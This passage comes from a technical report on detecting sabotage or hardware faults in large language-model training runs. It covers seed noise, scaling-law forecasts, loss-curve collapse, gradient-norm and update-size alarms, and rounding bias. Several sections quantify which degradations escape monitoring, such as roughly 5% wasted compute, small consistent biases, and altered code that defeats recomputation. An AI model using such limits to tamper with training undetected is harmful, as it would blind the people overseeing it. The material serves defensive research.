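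The next table shows how the result changes with the number of clean runs, allowing for the uncertainty in $s$.

| Clean runs | Minimum detectable effect | Equivalent share of tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 nats | 25% |
| 3 | 0.012 nats | 13% |
| 5 | 0.009 nats | 9% |
| 10 | 0.0076 nats | 8% |
| Unlimited | 0.0067 nats | 7% |

The first few clean runs help most, mainly because they improve the estimate of $\sigma$. Going from five to ten improves the result by only about one percentage point. No number of clean runs can bring the result below 7%, because the suspect run is a single run with its own random variation.

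To detect a smaller degradation, the investigator also has to repeat the suspect run, with the same possibly altered code and data. Five suspect and five clean runs could detect a loss of about 5% of the tokens. Detecting a loss of 1% would take about 110 runs of each kind. That many runs is feasible for a model with 50 million weights, but nobody would do it for a run that occupies thousands of processors for months. Repeating the run would also miss a fault that someone introduced by hand during the original, because a repeat reproduces only causes that are still present.

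In a run of $10^{25}$ operations, wasting a given fraction of the compute raises the loss less than half as much, so the same 0.009 nats would correspond to wasting about 20%. The spread between seeds may well shrink with scale, but unless it shrinks as fast as this effect, final loss becomes a less sensitive measure of wasted compute as runs grow.

### Why smoothing a curve is not enough

A training loss curve has thousands of points, so it may seem that averaging them would solve the problem. It solves only part of it. The loss of run $r$ at step $t$ can be written as

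$$L_r(t) = \mu(t) + b_r(t) + \varepsilon_r(t)$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the average curve of many honest runs, $b_r(t)$ is how far this run lies above or below that average, and $\varepsilon_r(t)$ is noise from the particular batch. Batch noise is largely independent from one step to the next, so averaging over $w$ steps shrinks it by a factor of about $\sqrt{w}$. The offset $b_r(t)$ changes slowly because successive steps use almost the same weights. It therefore survives the averaging.

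If batches make the loss vary by 0.05 nats from step to step, averaging 10,000 steps reduces this noise to 0.0005 nats. Averaging doesn't reduce the differences between runs, however. If runs without deliberate degradation differ by 0.0027 nats, the uncertainty in comparing two smoothed curves is still more than five times the remaining step-to-step noise.

Liu and Zheng's team smoothed each curve heavily before comparing runs. Each point was 99% the previous smoothed value and 1% the new loss, which cuts independent noise by a factor of about 14. The average gaps after smoothing were 0.011 and 0.016 nats. Some of the larger gap may still be batch noise, since runs with different data orders, unlike runs that differ only in their starting weights, train on different text at the same step.

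Smoothing is more useful when a fault begins mid-run, because comparing loss before and after the fault cancels much of the run's own offset, as long as that offset stays steady. For comparisons between runs, *Signal and Noise* recommends averaging the last few checkpoints of each run before calculating the standard deviation across seeds, so that each run counts once however many checkpoints it has.

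## Comparing a single large run with predictions from smaller ones

A company usually trains its largest model once, so an investigator has no second run to compare it with. The investigator has to forecast the expected loss instead, usually with a scaling law fitted to much smaller runs of the same recipe. The smallest degradation this comparison can detect depends on how wrong the forecast could be and on how much the loss varies between runs without deliberate degradation.

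### Fitting a law to small runs

For their OpenEuroLLM scaling law, Ajroldi and colleagues tried at least 15 settings of learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and number of training tokens, and kept the best. They set aside the results for the largest of their six model sizes, 1.7 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the rest. The fitting program starts from a guess at the formula's constants and adjusts them until the gaps between predicted and measured losses stop shrinking. The team used a penalty that limits the influence of any badly fitting run, and repeated the search from many starting guesses because a single search can settle on poor values. They then used the fitted formula to predict the losses they had set aside.

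They tried two formulas. The older one is known as the Chinchilla form, after a DeepMind model from 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for having too few weights $N$ and too few tokens $D$. In the project's data, however, extra tokens helped large models more than small ones, which separate penalties cannot reproduce. The newer formula, Skaling, which the earlier examples used for weights and tokens, raises the sum of the two penalties to a power so that they interact. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 with Skaling.

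At that model's scale, where the slope is about 0.09 nats, the Chinchilla form's error is as large as the effect of losing 18% of the compute, and Skaling's is as large as the effect of losing 6%. If the errors behave like standard deviations, the $2.5\sigma$ rule puts the smallest detectable loss of compute at about 38% with the Chinchilla form and 14% with Skaling. Both forecasts come from the same runs, so the choice of formula alone accounts for the difference.

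Even 14% is probably optimistic for a frontier run. The model that the team set aside was only 1.7 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. The formula also predicts the best result of at least 15 attempts, whereas a team does a large run only once, with settings that it also has to extrapolate. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, the predicted learning rates and batch sizes differed from the best ones by 37% and 22% on average. Such errors always raise the loss, though perhaps only slightly, because loss changes slowly near the best settings. An undegraded large run will therefore tend to finish slightly above the forecast, as a degraded one would.

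### How the error grows with distance

Suppose the small runs fix the loss exactly at some amount of compute but leave a relative error of $\epsilon$ in the exponent $g$ of the compute law. At $r$ times that compute, the reducible loss that the law predicts is

$$R\,r^{-g(1+\epsilon)} = R\,\left(r^{1+\epsilon}\right)^{-g}$$

where $R$ is the reducible loss at the starting point. The forecast is therefore wrong by as much as if someone had misjudged the compute by a factor of $r^{\epsilon}$. With a 2% error in the exponent, that factor is 1.05 for a tenfold extrapolation and 1.15 for a thousandfold one. Uncertainty in the irreducible loss adds to this.

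The forecast also depends on which small runs are used. Many teams train every small model on the same number of tokens per weight, often about 20. The two penalties in the formula then change almost together, so the fit cannot separate the loss caused by too few weights from the loss caused by too few tokens. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested the consequences with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million weights. In 97.3% of comparisons, sets of runs that varied the ratio freely predicted new losses better than sets restricted to fixed ratios. Small runs at a single ratio are enough to forecast a large run at that same ratio, because they pin down the combined effect of weights and tokens there. The forecast becomes unreliable when the large run uses another ratio, for example because the company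 decided to train it for longer.

Older work found much larger forecast errors. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, first released in 2024, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to the losses of 485 published models. The best error they typically achieved was 4% of the loss. At a loss of 2.10 nats, that is 0.084 nats, which is as much as losing 60% of the compute would add and 15 times the error that Ajroldi's team later achieved with Skaling. The 4% figure comes from model families that many different teams had trained for other purposes, so it describes how well an outsider could forecast from public records better than how well a company can forecast from runs designed for the task.

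Choshen's team also thought that variation between seeds made a better result unlikely, because earlier papers had reported differences of up to 3.5% between restarts of the same model. The more recent experiments measured spreads well under 1% of the loss. The 3.5% is a maximum and the recent figures are standard deviations, so they aren't comparable, but 3.5% looks too pessimistic for a carefully controlled recipe.

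Their other finding, which has held up better, is that a single badly behaved model in the fit could make the forecast inaccurate. Leaving out each small model in turn to see how well the others predicted it did not identify which one was responsible. They recommend using at least five models, and often found several small ones more useful than one large one. The forecast's sensitivity to a single model is also a security problem, because someone who can spoil one of the small runs may be able to raise the forecast loss and so make a degraded large run look normal.

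### Comparing whole curves

A forecast of final loss uses one number from a run that recorded its loss thousands of times. Researchers found in 2025 that they could use the rest of the curve too. If $L(x)$ is the loss after a fraction $x$ of training, they plot

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x)}{L(1)}$$

so that a run with a loss of 2.6 nats halfway and 2.5 at the end has a value of 1.04 halfway and 1 at the end. Under the right conditions, the curves of small and large models then lie on top of each other. This is called collapse, and it lets a cheap run serve as the reference for an expensive one.

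Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, first reported the effect and gave a simple explanation for it. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of a penalty for too few weights, $N^{-\nu}$, and a penalty for too few tokens so far, $(xD)^{-\mu}$. If a team increases tokens with model size in the compute-optimal way, the token penalty at the end of training is always the same multiple $r$ of the weight penalty. Dividing the reducible loss by its final value then gives

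$$\ell(x) = \frac{1 + r\,x^{-\mu}}{1 + r}$$

The result doesn't depend on model size, so every model follows the same curve. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but Qiu's team found that the curves matched even more closely when the learning rate fell during training. For up to the last half of the run, curves from different model sizes differed by less than the variation in one model's loss between random seeds.

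A comparison can detect differences smaller than seed noise because a run whose loss is slightly high at 70% of training usually still has a slightly high loss at the end. Dividing by the run's own final loss therefore removes most of the slowly changing offset that smoothing leaves.

Qiu's language-style models had only 10 to 80 million weights and learned to predict chess moves or pieces of images. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to ordinary language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. Qiu's team had subtracted the irreducible loss before dividing, but Bergsma's team got the best match by dividing the plain loss. They found that the curves coincide if all the runs share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight and the same optimizer timescale

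$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

Here $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, $\eta$ the learning rate, $D$ the total number of tokens and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This makes old updates gradually fade, and the timescale $\tau$ is roughly the fraction of the run over which an update survives. Meta's Llama-2 models differed in both timescale and tokens per weight, and their loss curves do not collapse onto a single curve. A company therefore has to plan its small runs for this comparison and hold tokens per weight fixed across them. A scaling law fitted to such runs is unreliable at other ratios, so a company that also wants a scaling law for those ratios needs a second set of small runs.

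A run's loss can't be divided by its final value until the run ends. Bergsma's team considered two substitutes. The first is a final loss predicted by a scaling law fitted to the smaller models, which brings in all the forecast error just described. The second, which they used, is the divisor that makes the stretch between 25% and 50% of training fit the smallest model's curve as closely as possible. Any later departure from that curve, called the residual, suggests that something has changed.

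The second method assumes that the first half of the run is sound. A fault present from the start also raises the divisor, so it mostly cancels out. If 5% of every step were wasted in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 80 billion tokens, its loss halfway through would, by the Skaling formula, be 0.0051 nats above that of a sound run. Dividing each curve by its own final loss reduces the difference to 0.0003, equivalent to less than 0.0007 nats, which removes nearly seven eighths of the signal.

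The missing signal is in the divisor, which is also a prediction of the final loss. An investigator can compare this prediction with the scaling-law forecast halfway through training instead of waiting for the end, although forecast error still limits what the comparison can show. These predictions can be quite good. In tests on weight decay, Bergsma's team could pick a near-best setting after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion.

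### The Celerity run

The chip company Cerebras, where Bergsma's team works, used collapse to investigate a real fault while training Celerity, a family of five models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. One run trained the 1.8-billion-weight model on 234 tokens per weight, or about 420 billion tokens. More than 90% of the way through that run, the smoothed training loss suddenly rose.

From that curve alone, the likely cause seemed to be something in the last tenth of the data, such as repeated text. The team instead compared the run with the 500-million-weight model, which had trained on the same number of tokens per weight using only about 8% as much compute. The residual showed that the two curves had begun to separate near 60% of training, so the raw curve had looked normal for roughly 125 billion tokens after the fault began.

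The earlier date matched a restart of the job on a different set of machines. The team ran short tests with different batch sizes and measured how far each one strayed from the reference curve. They traced the fault to a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip. This kernel calculated the loss, and it made numerical errors only with certain microbatch sizes (a microbatch is the part of a batch that the hardware processes at one time). They fixed the kernel and restarted from a point before the curves separated, and the new curve followed the reference closely.

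This is the clearest public case of a small run exposing a fault that a large run's own loss curve had hidden. The conditions were favourable, because the fault began mid-run, after the stretch used for alignment, and eventually grew large enough to raise the raw loss. Bergsma's team published no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, so the case doesn't show how small a fault the residual could reliably detect.

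Honest runs can also depart from the reference. At 234 tokens per weight, the larger Celerity models separated from the smaller ones late in training because their training loss improved unusually fast, while their validation loss stayed in line with projections. An alarm based on the gap between actual and predicted training loss could have falsely flagged these runs. Because the training loss was lower than predicted, this could also have hidden a small degradation. An investigator should at least check whether the validation loss has moved too.

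Badly chosen settings also prevent collapse. Qiu's team scaled the learning rate wrongly in one set of models, and the normalized curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were nearly identical. The residual is therefore very sensitive but gives little indication of the cause. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a replay of the suspect steps, before concluding that anyone tampered with the run.

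### When the small runs share the fault

The Celerity comparison worked because the reference run was free of the fault. Small and large runs usually share the same training code, data and tokenizer, and a fault in any of these can affect all of them. If every run wastes a fraction $f$ of its compute, the scaling law becomes

$$L(C) = E + A\left[(1-f)\,C\right]^{-g} = E + \left[A\,(1-f)^{-g}\right]C^{-g}$$

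This is the original law with a slightly larger constant in place of $A$. The formula fits the degraded runs as well as it would have fitted undegraded ones, and the large run matches the forecast. With 5% waste and the exponent from OpenEuroLLM, the constant is 0.4% too large. Nobody could recognise that as wrong, because the constants in published laws differ enormously between model families. The loss curves of the degraded runs would also collapse onto a single curve.

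The investigator needs a reference from outside the contaminated set, such as small runs from before the suspected change, because a more accurate scaling law does not solve this problem. The investigator can then repeat one of those runs with the old settings but the current code and data. This is again a comparison between small models, so the variation between seeds limits what it can detect. With five old and five new runs of the small OpenEuroLLM model, that limit was about 5% of the tokens. The comparison would still miss a fault older than the oldest reference.

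Some faults appear only in large runs, for instance because they depend on the number of machines. A forecast from small runs is not affected by such a fault, so the large run falls short of it. But a scaling law that is starting to fail outside its tested range may produce the same shortfall. More small runs would not distinguish the two causes, but a run of intermediate size might, if it showed that the shortfall began abruptly between two sizes.

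### When the recipe changes

Companies rarely train a new large model with exactly the same recipe as the last one. Suppose a new recipe makes each unit of compute 30% more effective, and a saboteur wastes 10% of the compute. The run still performs as well as the old recipe would with 17% more compute. Because it beats the previous trend, the team may well be pleased with the result.

Ordinary progress is fast enough to hide a degradation of several percent. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or roughly 5% a month. A saboteur who wasted 5% of the compute would therefore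 set the company back by about a month, and a schedule can slip that far for many reasons. The estimate comes from benchmark scores of models trained with at most $10^{19}$ operations, so the pace at a frontier company could be quite different.

OpenAI's losses show how abruptly a trend can change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any later training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. These values are much lower than those in the earlier examples because the test text is OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

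Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. An analyst extending the first line by nine months would have expected a fall of 0.017 nats, while the second line gives 0.117. Sabotage could therefore have raised a new model's loss by 0.1 nats, and the model would still have matched the old trend.

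OpenAI's researchers would not rely on such a crude forecast. The chart plots loss against release date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes it plotted loss against training compute. Without compute figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a model did better because OpenAI used a better recipe or more compute. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a chart of his company's losses, also plotted over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, confirms that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it cannot reveal a degradation in that stage.

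The first line may also have been a poor baseline. A commenter on LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in the meantime at once. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little pretraining progress in the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved through other kinds of training. If gw is right, ordinary technical problems held back a leading company's base models for two years. A long stretch of disappointing losses is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a trend fitted to such a stretch sets far too low a standard for the next model.

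The unit of measurement can also change between recipes. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss rises from 0.91 to 1.01 nats. That increase is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem.

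The best protection is to train a new set of small models whenever the recipe changes, and to measure the effect of each change separately. Developers can then compare the large run with its own forecast rather than only with its predecessor. But some improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a change equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by 4 at $10^{25}$. If the small runs show only part of such a gain, the predicted loss for the large run will be too high. The run could then lose a substantial share of its compute and still finish below the predicted loss.

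## What gradient norms and update sizes reveal

A loss curve shows a fault only after it has changed the weights. The gradient norm and the size of the weight update measure each correction as the optimizer makes it, so they can expose a large error in the step where it occurs. A small error repeated at every step barely changes either of them, even if it eventually does more damage than a large one.

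### How much an error lengthens the gradient

Suppose the correct gradient is $g$ and a fault adds an error $e$. The norm becomes

$$\lVert g+e\rVert = \sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + 2\,g\cdot e + \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The middle term depends on the error's direction relative to the gradient. A gradient has one dimension for each weight, and in a space with billions of dimensions, an error unrelated to the gradient is almost exactly perpendicular to it, so this term nearly vanishes. If the error is $r$ times as long as the gradient, the norm then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. An error 5% as long as the gradient therefore raises the norm by about 0.125%, since $\sqrt{1+0.05^2}\approx1.00125$.

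| Length of error relative to gradient | Rise in norm if unrelated | Rise in norm if it points along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.125% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 100% | 41% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 905% | 1,000% |

The norm also varies from step to step because batches differ. If its standard deviation is 10% of its average, a rise of 0.125% is one eightieth of a standard deviation. By the $2.5\sigma$ rule, an investigator would have to average about 40,000 steps to detect it, and the norm's baseline would have to stay constant throughout.

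Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) note in *ZClip* that the typical gradient norm often falls as training proceeds. Their method therefore compares each norm with a running average and standard deviation, and shortens any gradient whose norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average, an error unrelated to the gradient would have to be three quarters as long as the gradient to push an otherwise average step past that threshold.

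The running average makes the method good at catching spikes and poor at catching lasting changes. Each new norm has a weight of 3%, so after 100 steps the average includes 95% of any permanent rise. The threshold is also too low for a sabotage alarm. If norms follow a bell curve, as the method assumes over short windows, about one healthy step in 160 exceeds it. Shortening a few extra gradients does little harm, but thousands of false alarms would be too many to investigate.

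A single norm for the whole model can also miss a large change in one part of it. *AdaGC* (2025) reports that spikes appear in different arrays of weights at different times, and recommends a separate limit for each array. If one layer's gradient norm is a tenth of the whole model's, doubling it raises the overall norm by only 1.5%, but a separate norm for each layer would show the doubling.

### Errors on real faulty machines

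Ma and colleagues also measured the size of these errors on real hardware in their side-by-side comparison of 15 faulty machines with healthy ones. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware. To isolate the error of a single step, the team copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after each update.

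In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1% as long as the correct gradient. On the median machine, the worst step had an error of 0.8%, which would lengthen the gradient by about 0.003% if the two were unrelated. Some individual values inside the model were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but they were too few to change the total much. On some machines, the errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results.

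When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the weights drifted apart without a visible change in the pretraining loss. The drift rate was similar on most machines, even though some made errors far more often. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hardware mainly triggered the drift, which then grew because training is sensitive to tiny perturbations. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of damage.

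Faulty machines usually did just as little harm during fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, but there was one severe exception. A 7-billion-weight model scored 56% on a reading-comprehension test called CosmosQA before fine-tuning and 91% after fine-tuning on a healthy machine. On one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the resulting model scored zero. Spikes on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

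The machine that produced the useless model had a gradient error of at most 0.4% in the single-step test, while the machine with the 5.1% error produced a model that scored 91%. The two tests used different models and tasks, and hardware faults depend on the workload, but the results still show that a small gradient error in one test doesn't guarantee a sound model in another. Close monitoring can also suppress the fault. One machine made errors at every step during the single-step test but only rarely when the researchers compared results inside each layer, probably because the extra checks reduced the load on the hardware.

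*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a follow-up with 12 faulty machines, found that the damage depended heavily on how stable the training was. With a moderate learning rate, the worst final loss was 2.679 nats, against 2.6745 on healthy hardware. The 0.0045-nat gap is less than twice the spread between seeds in the small OpenEuroLLM model, so it would have been hard to notice without an identical run on healthy hardware. With a learning rate ten times as high, training on one faulty machine diverged, and the number of runs that ended at least 0.5% worse rose from zero to five.

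### Update size and attention logits

The optimizer doesn't apply the gradient directly. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Apart from small corrections and weight decay, it calculates

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \qquad u_t = \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

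where $u_t$ is the update and $\eta$ the learning rate. With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000.

When a gradient suddenly grows, $m_t$ reacts faster than $\sqrt{v_t}$ and the update jumps. If every gradient is twice as large for thousands of steps, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ both double and the update returns to its old size. A steady rescaling of the gradient would therefore show up in the gradient norm but not in the update size. If a run instead uses a lower learning rate than the one logged, the updates shrink in proportion, while the gradient norm may hardly change at first. An investigator who logs both gradient norm and update size can tell these two cases apart.

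Attention logits are a more specialised signal. They are scores that the model converts into positive weights adding up to one, which set how strongly each token draws on the others. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that the largest logit normally changes smoothly during training. When the researchers corrupted the operation that appears to calculate the logits, it jumped to between 3,000 and $3\times10^{20}$. They consider such a jump strong evidence of corruption, whereas a spike in the loss or gradient norm can come from ordinary training.

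The gradient norm stayed near 2 in most runs, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, or to infinity. Faults in the forward pass produced no such spikes.

These faults were extreme because computers store each number as a fraction, which gives its digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in their first experiment, the final loss rose measurably only for exponent bits that change a value by a factor of at least 256. A random bit flip therefore tends to be either harmless or enormous, while someone who deliberately alters a calculation can choose any size in between.

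### What clipping hides

Many recipes clip gradients at a norm of 1.0. If the log records the norm after clipping, every gradient above that limit appears as exactly 1.0, whether its original norm was 2 or $10^{19}$, so anyone monitoring the run needs the norm before clipping.

Clipping shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, so a corrupted value that dominates the gradient still dominates it after clipping, and the useful part nearly disappears. In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical entry has a size of about 0.00013. A single entry that makes up the whole clipped gradient is about 7,700 times as large. The average of squared gradients for that weight would take roughly 11,000 steps to return to normal, and until then the weight would hardly learn. Losing one weight does little harm, which helps explain why so many faults leave no trace in the loss.

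An infinite gradient norm makes the clipping factor zero, so the whole batch contributes nothing to the update. The optimizer still changes the weights, using only stored information from earlier gradients. When many machines combine their gradients, one infinite value can cancel the contribution of all of them for that step. The loss may look normal afterwards, but a check for infinite values before clipping catches the fault immediately.

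Even so, clipping prevents worse damage. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned it off, a single corrupted gradient drove the average of squared gradients to infinity, and the affected weights stopped changing.

### How well alarms work

Altenbernd and colleagues built an alarm that combines update size and gradient norm. At each step they calculate the root-mean-square update within each group of weights and take the largest, $R_t$. The alarm goes off when

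$$|R_t-R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during warm-up, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the pre-clipping gradient norm since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. An infinite or undefined norm also triggers the alarm. The system then recomputes the step before continuing.

The alarm formula is meant to ignore small disturbances, so it requires a larger change in update size when the gradient norm rises less. With $\alpha=0.05$, a jump of 100 in the norm lowers the required change to $2\mu$. An unrelated 5% error raises a norm of 2 by 0.0025, and if that were the only rise, the alarm would require a change of $400\mu$.

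The method worked well for large errors. The team trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps, in the two operations where faults did the most harm. The faults raised the final loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 nats, while clean runs with different seeds varied by 0.002 or less. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. With recomputation, the final loss matched that of clean runs at all three sizes, and each step took about 1% longer.

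The alarm never went off in clean training. If that result covers all 21 clean runs, or 210,000 steps, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm in 70,000 steps, at 95% confidence and assuming independent steps. At that rate, a run of three million steps would have about 43 false alarms.

Xia and colleagues tested the same alarm and their own TrainSDC system on smaller faults. They trained two models from random weights, using the designs of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and injected about one fault per step. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a fault-free run.

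| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 nats | Diverged | 0.0230 nats | Diverged |
| Alarm on loss spikes | 0.0172 | 0.115 | 0.0217 | 0.125 |
| Alarm of Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
| TrainSDC | Below 0.0001 | 0.0006 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

With the alarm on update size and gradient norm, the small faults did two to four times as much lasting damage as the large ones, because the alarm missed more of them. The alarm on loss spikes hardly reduced the damage from small faults. Xia's team may not have tuned a competing method as carefully as its own, and it measured an overhead of 11% to 12% for that method instead of 1%. But the pattern fits the alarm's formula.

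TrainSDC checks parts of the forward pass more directly. It calculates some quantities twice and compares the results, and it checks for unusual signal growth within selected layers. Across three fault sizes, these checks caught 71% of forward-pass faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model. For the smallest faults, the rates were 43% and 41%. One of 1,628 clean steps (0.061%) set off an alarm.

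TrainSDC succeeds partly by detecting faults and partly by rescaling gradients during the backward pass so that bit flips more often shrink a value than enlarge it. In the Llama model, rescaling alone reduced the loss added by small faults to 0.0003 nats. Rescaling would not protect against someone who altered the calculation itself.

Recomputing a step has a similar limit. It repairs an error only if the error does not recur, as with most random hardware faults. Altered code gives the same wrong answer twice, so the repeated step matches the first and the alarm looks false.

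Only three of the 18 fault incidents that Lei and colleagues found in production at ByteDance caused visible training failures. In one incident, on a job with about 10,000 processors, the loss and gradient norm both spiked clearly. But a spike doesn't identify its cause, because healthy runs spike too. Kumar and colleagues cite a model with 540 billion weights whose loss spiked more than 20 times, and the spikes did not consistently return when engineers replayed the same batches. A spike's failure to recur doesn't identify the cause either, because faulty hardware can produce much the same behavior. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs on faulty hardware from one checkpoint, in which some spiked at different steps and others did not spike at all.

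### Faults that fade and faults that persist

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, attention faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest final gap. The model calculates attention logits from these two sets of numbers. The resulting attention weights add up to one however large a corrupted logit is, so the signal leaving the attention mechanism has a fairly normal size. But the model draws on the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

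Faults in the values, the numbers that attention passes on from each token, reach later layers at full strength. They cause a larger spike in the loss, but later clean updates gradually undo the damage. The same pattern appeared when Xia's team injected faults a tenth as often or in a different layer.

Altenbernd and colleagues had found forward-pass faults mostly harmless. The disagreement may be partly because Xia's team could detect smaller effects. Altenbernd's team judged damage against a spread of 0.006 nats between seeds, while Xia's clean runs agreed within 0.0005 nats.

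### Why a consistent bias matters more than noise

Suppose a fault adds an error of length $s$ to every update for $T$ steps. Errors in independent random directions partly cancel, so their sum has a length of about $s\sqrt{T}$, while errors that all point the same way add up to $sT$. If each error is 5% as long as a normal update, then after 10,000 steps the random errors add up to about 5 normal updates and the consistent errors add up to 500. At any single step, both kinds of error can raise the gradient norm by the same amount.

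This sum leaves out how training responds to errors. If an error raises the loss, later gradients tend to counteract it, and random errors leave more opportunity for that. Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often they injected one severe fault. With a fault at one step in 1,000, the final loss was 4.30 nats, the same as without faults. It rose to 4.33 at one step in 100, 4.77 at one in 10 and 7.38 at every step. Between one in 100 and one in 10, ten times as many faults caused about 16 times the increase in final loss, since the model had less time to recover between them.

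*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced a real failure to a bias of this kind. For more than two years, people training a small GPT-2 model with a fast attention program had seen the loss explode after several thousand steps. The program stored results in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Rounding to the nearest available number is normally unbiased because it goes up about as often as down.

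In this model, several attention weights were often exactly 1, and the numbers they multiplied were mostly negative. Sums of such numbers tended to round away from zero. In one example, a sum of −4.704 became −4.719, an error of 0.3%. The next such sum was likely to err in the same direction.

These errors entered the gradient of the query weights as

$$\Delta g \approx a\sum_{T}\left(\delta^{\text{low}}_T-\delta^{\text{high}}_T\right)R$$

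where $a$ is a constant and $\delta_T$ is a quantity that the backward pass calculates for each token $T$, in low or high precision. $R$ is a pattern of weight changes that was nearly the same for different tokens and steps. If the differences in brackets had varied randomly in sign, they would have cancelled. Over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the explosion, their running total was consistently positive. Each step therefore pushed the weights a little further in the same direction until training broke down. Clipping at 1.0 was active throughout and did not prevent it.

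Qiu and Yao tested the explanation by changing the program so that no attention weight could equal exactly 1 in these cases. The change doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, but it removes the rounding bias. Training then remained stable for 600,000 steps. The evidence comes from one family of small models, but the sequence of interventions makes the cause unusually clear.

Permanent hardware defects can also produce errors that recur in the same place. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated such defects in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but moderate rates of faults in some circuits and number formats made training diverge. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the usual reasons to expect resilience, such as dilution among huge numbers of updates, apply to isolated errors but not necessarily to recurring ones.

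A bias is easier to find in the weights, where it accumulates, than in any one gradient. Qiu and Yao located the fault they studied by measuring each weight matrix's spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. One layer stood out, and within it a few attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel. An investigator can track the spectral norm for every layer every few hundred steps. This works best when the bias keeps increasing the same matrix's norm. To find a bias that changes the weights without making any of them unusually large, the investigator would need to compare them with weights from a clean run.

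## How small a capability loss evaluation suites can detect

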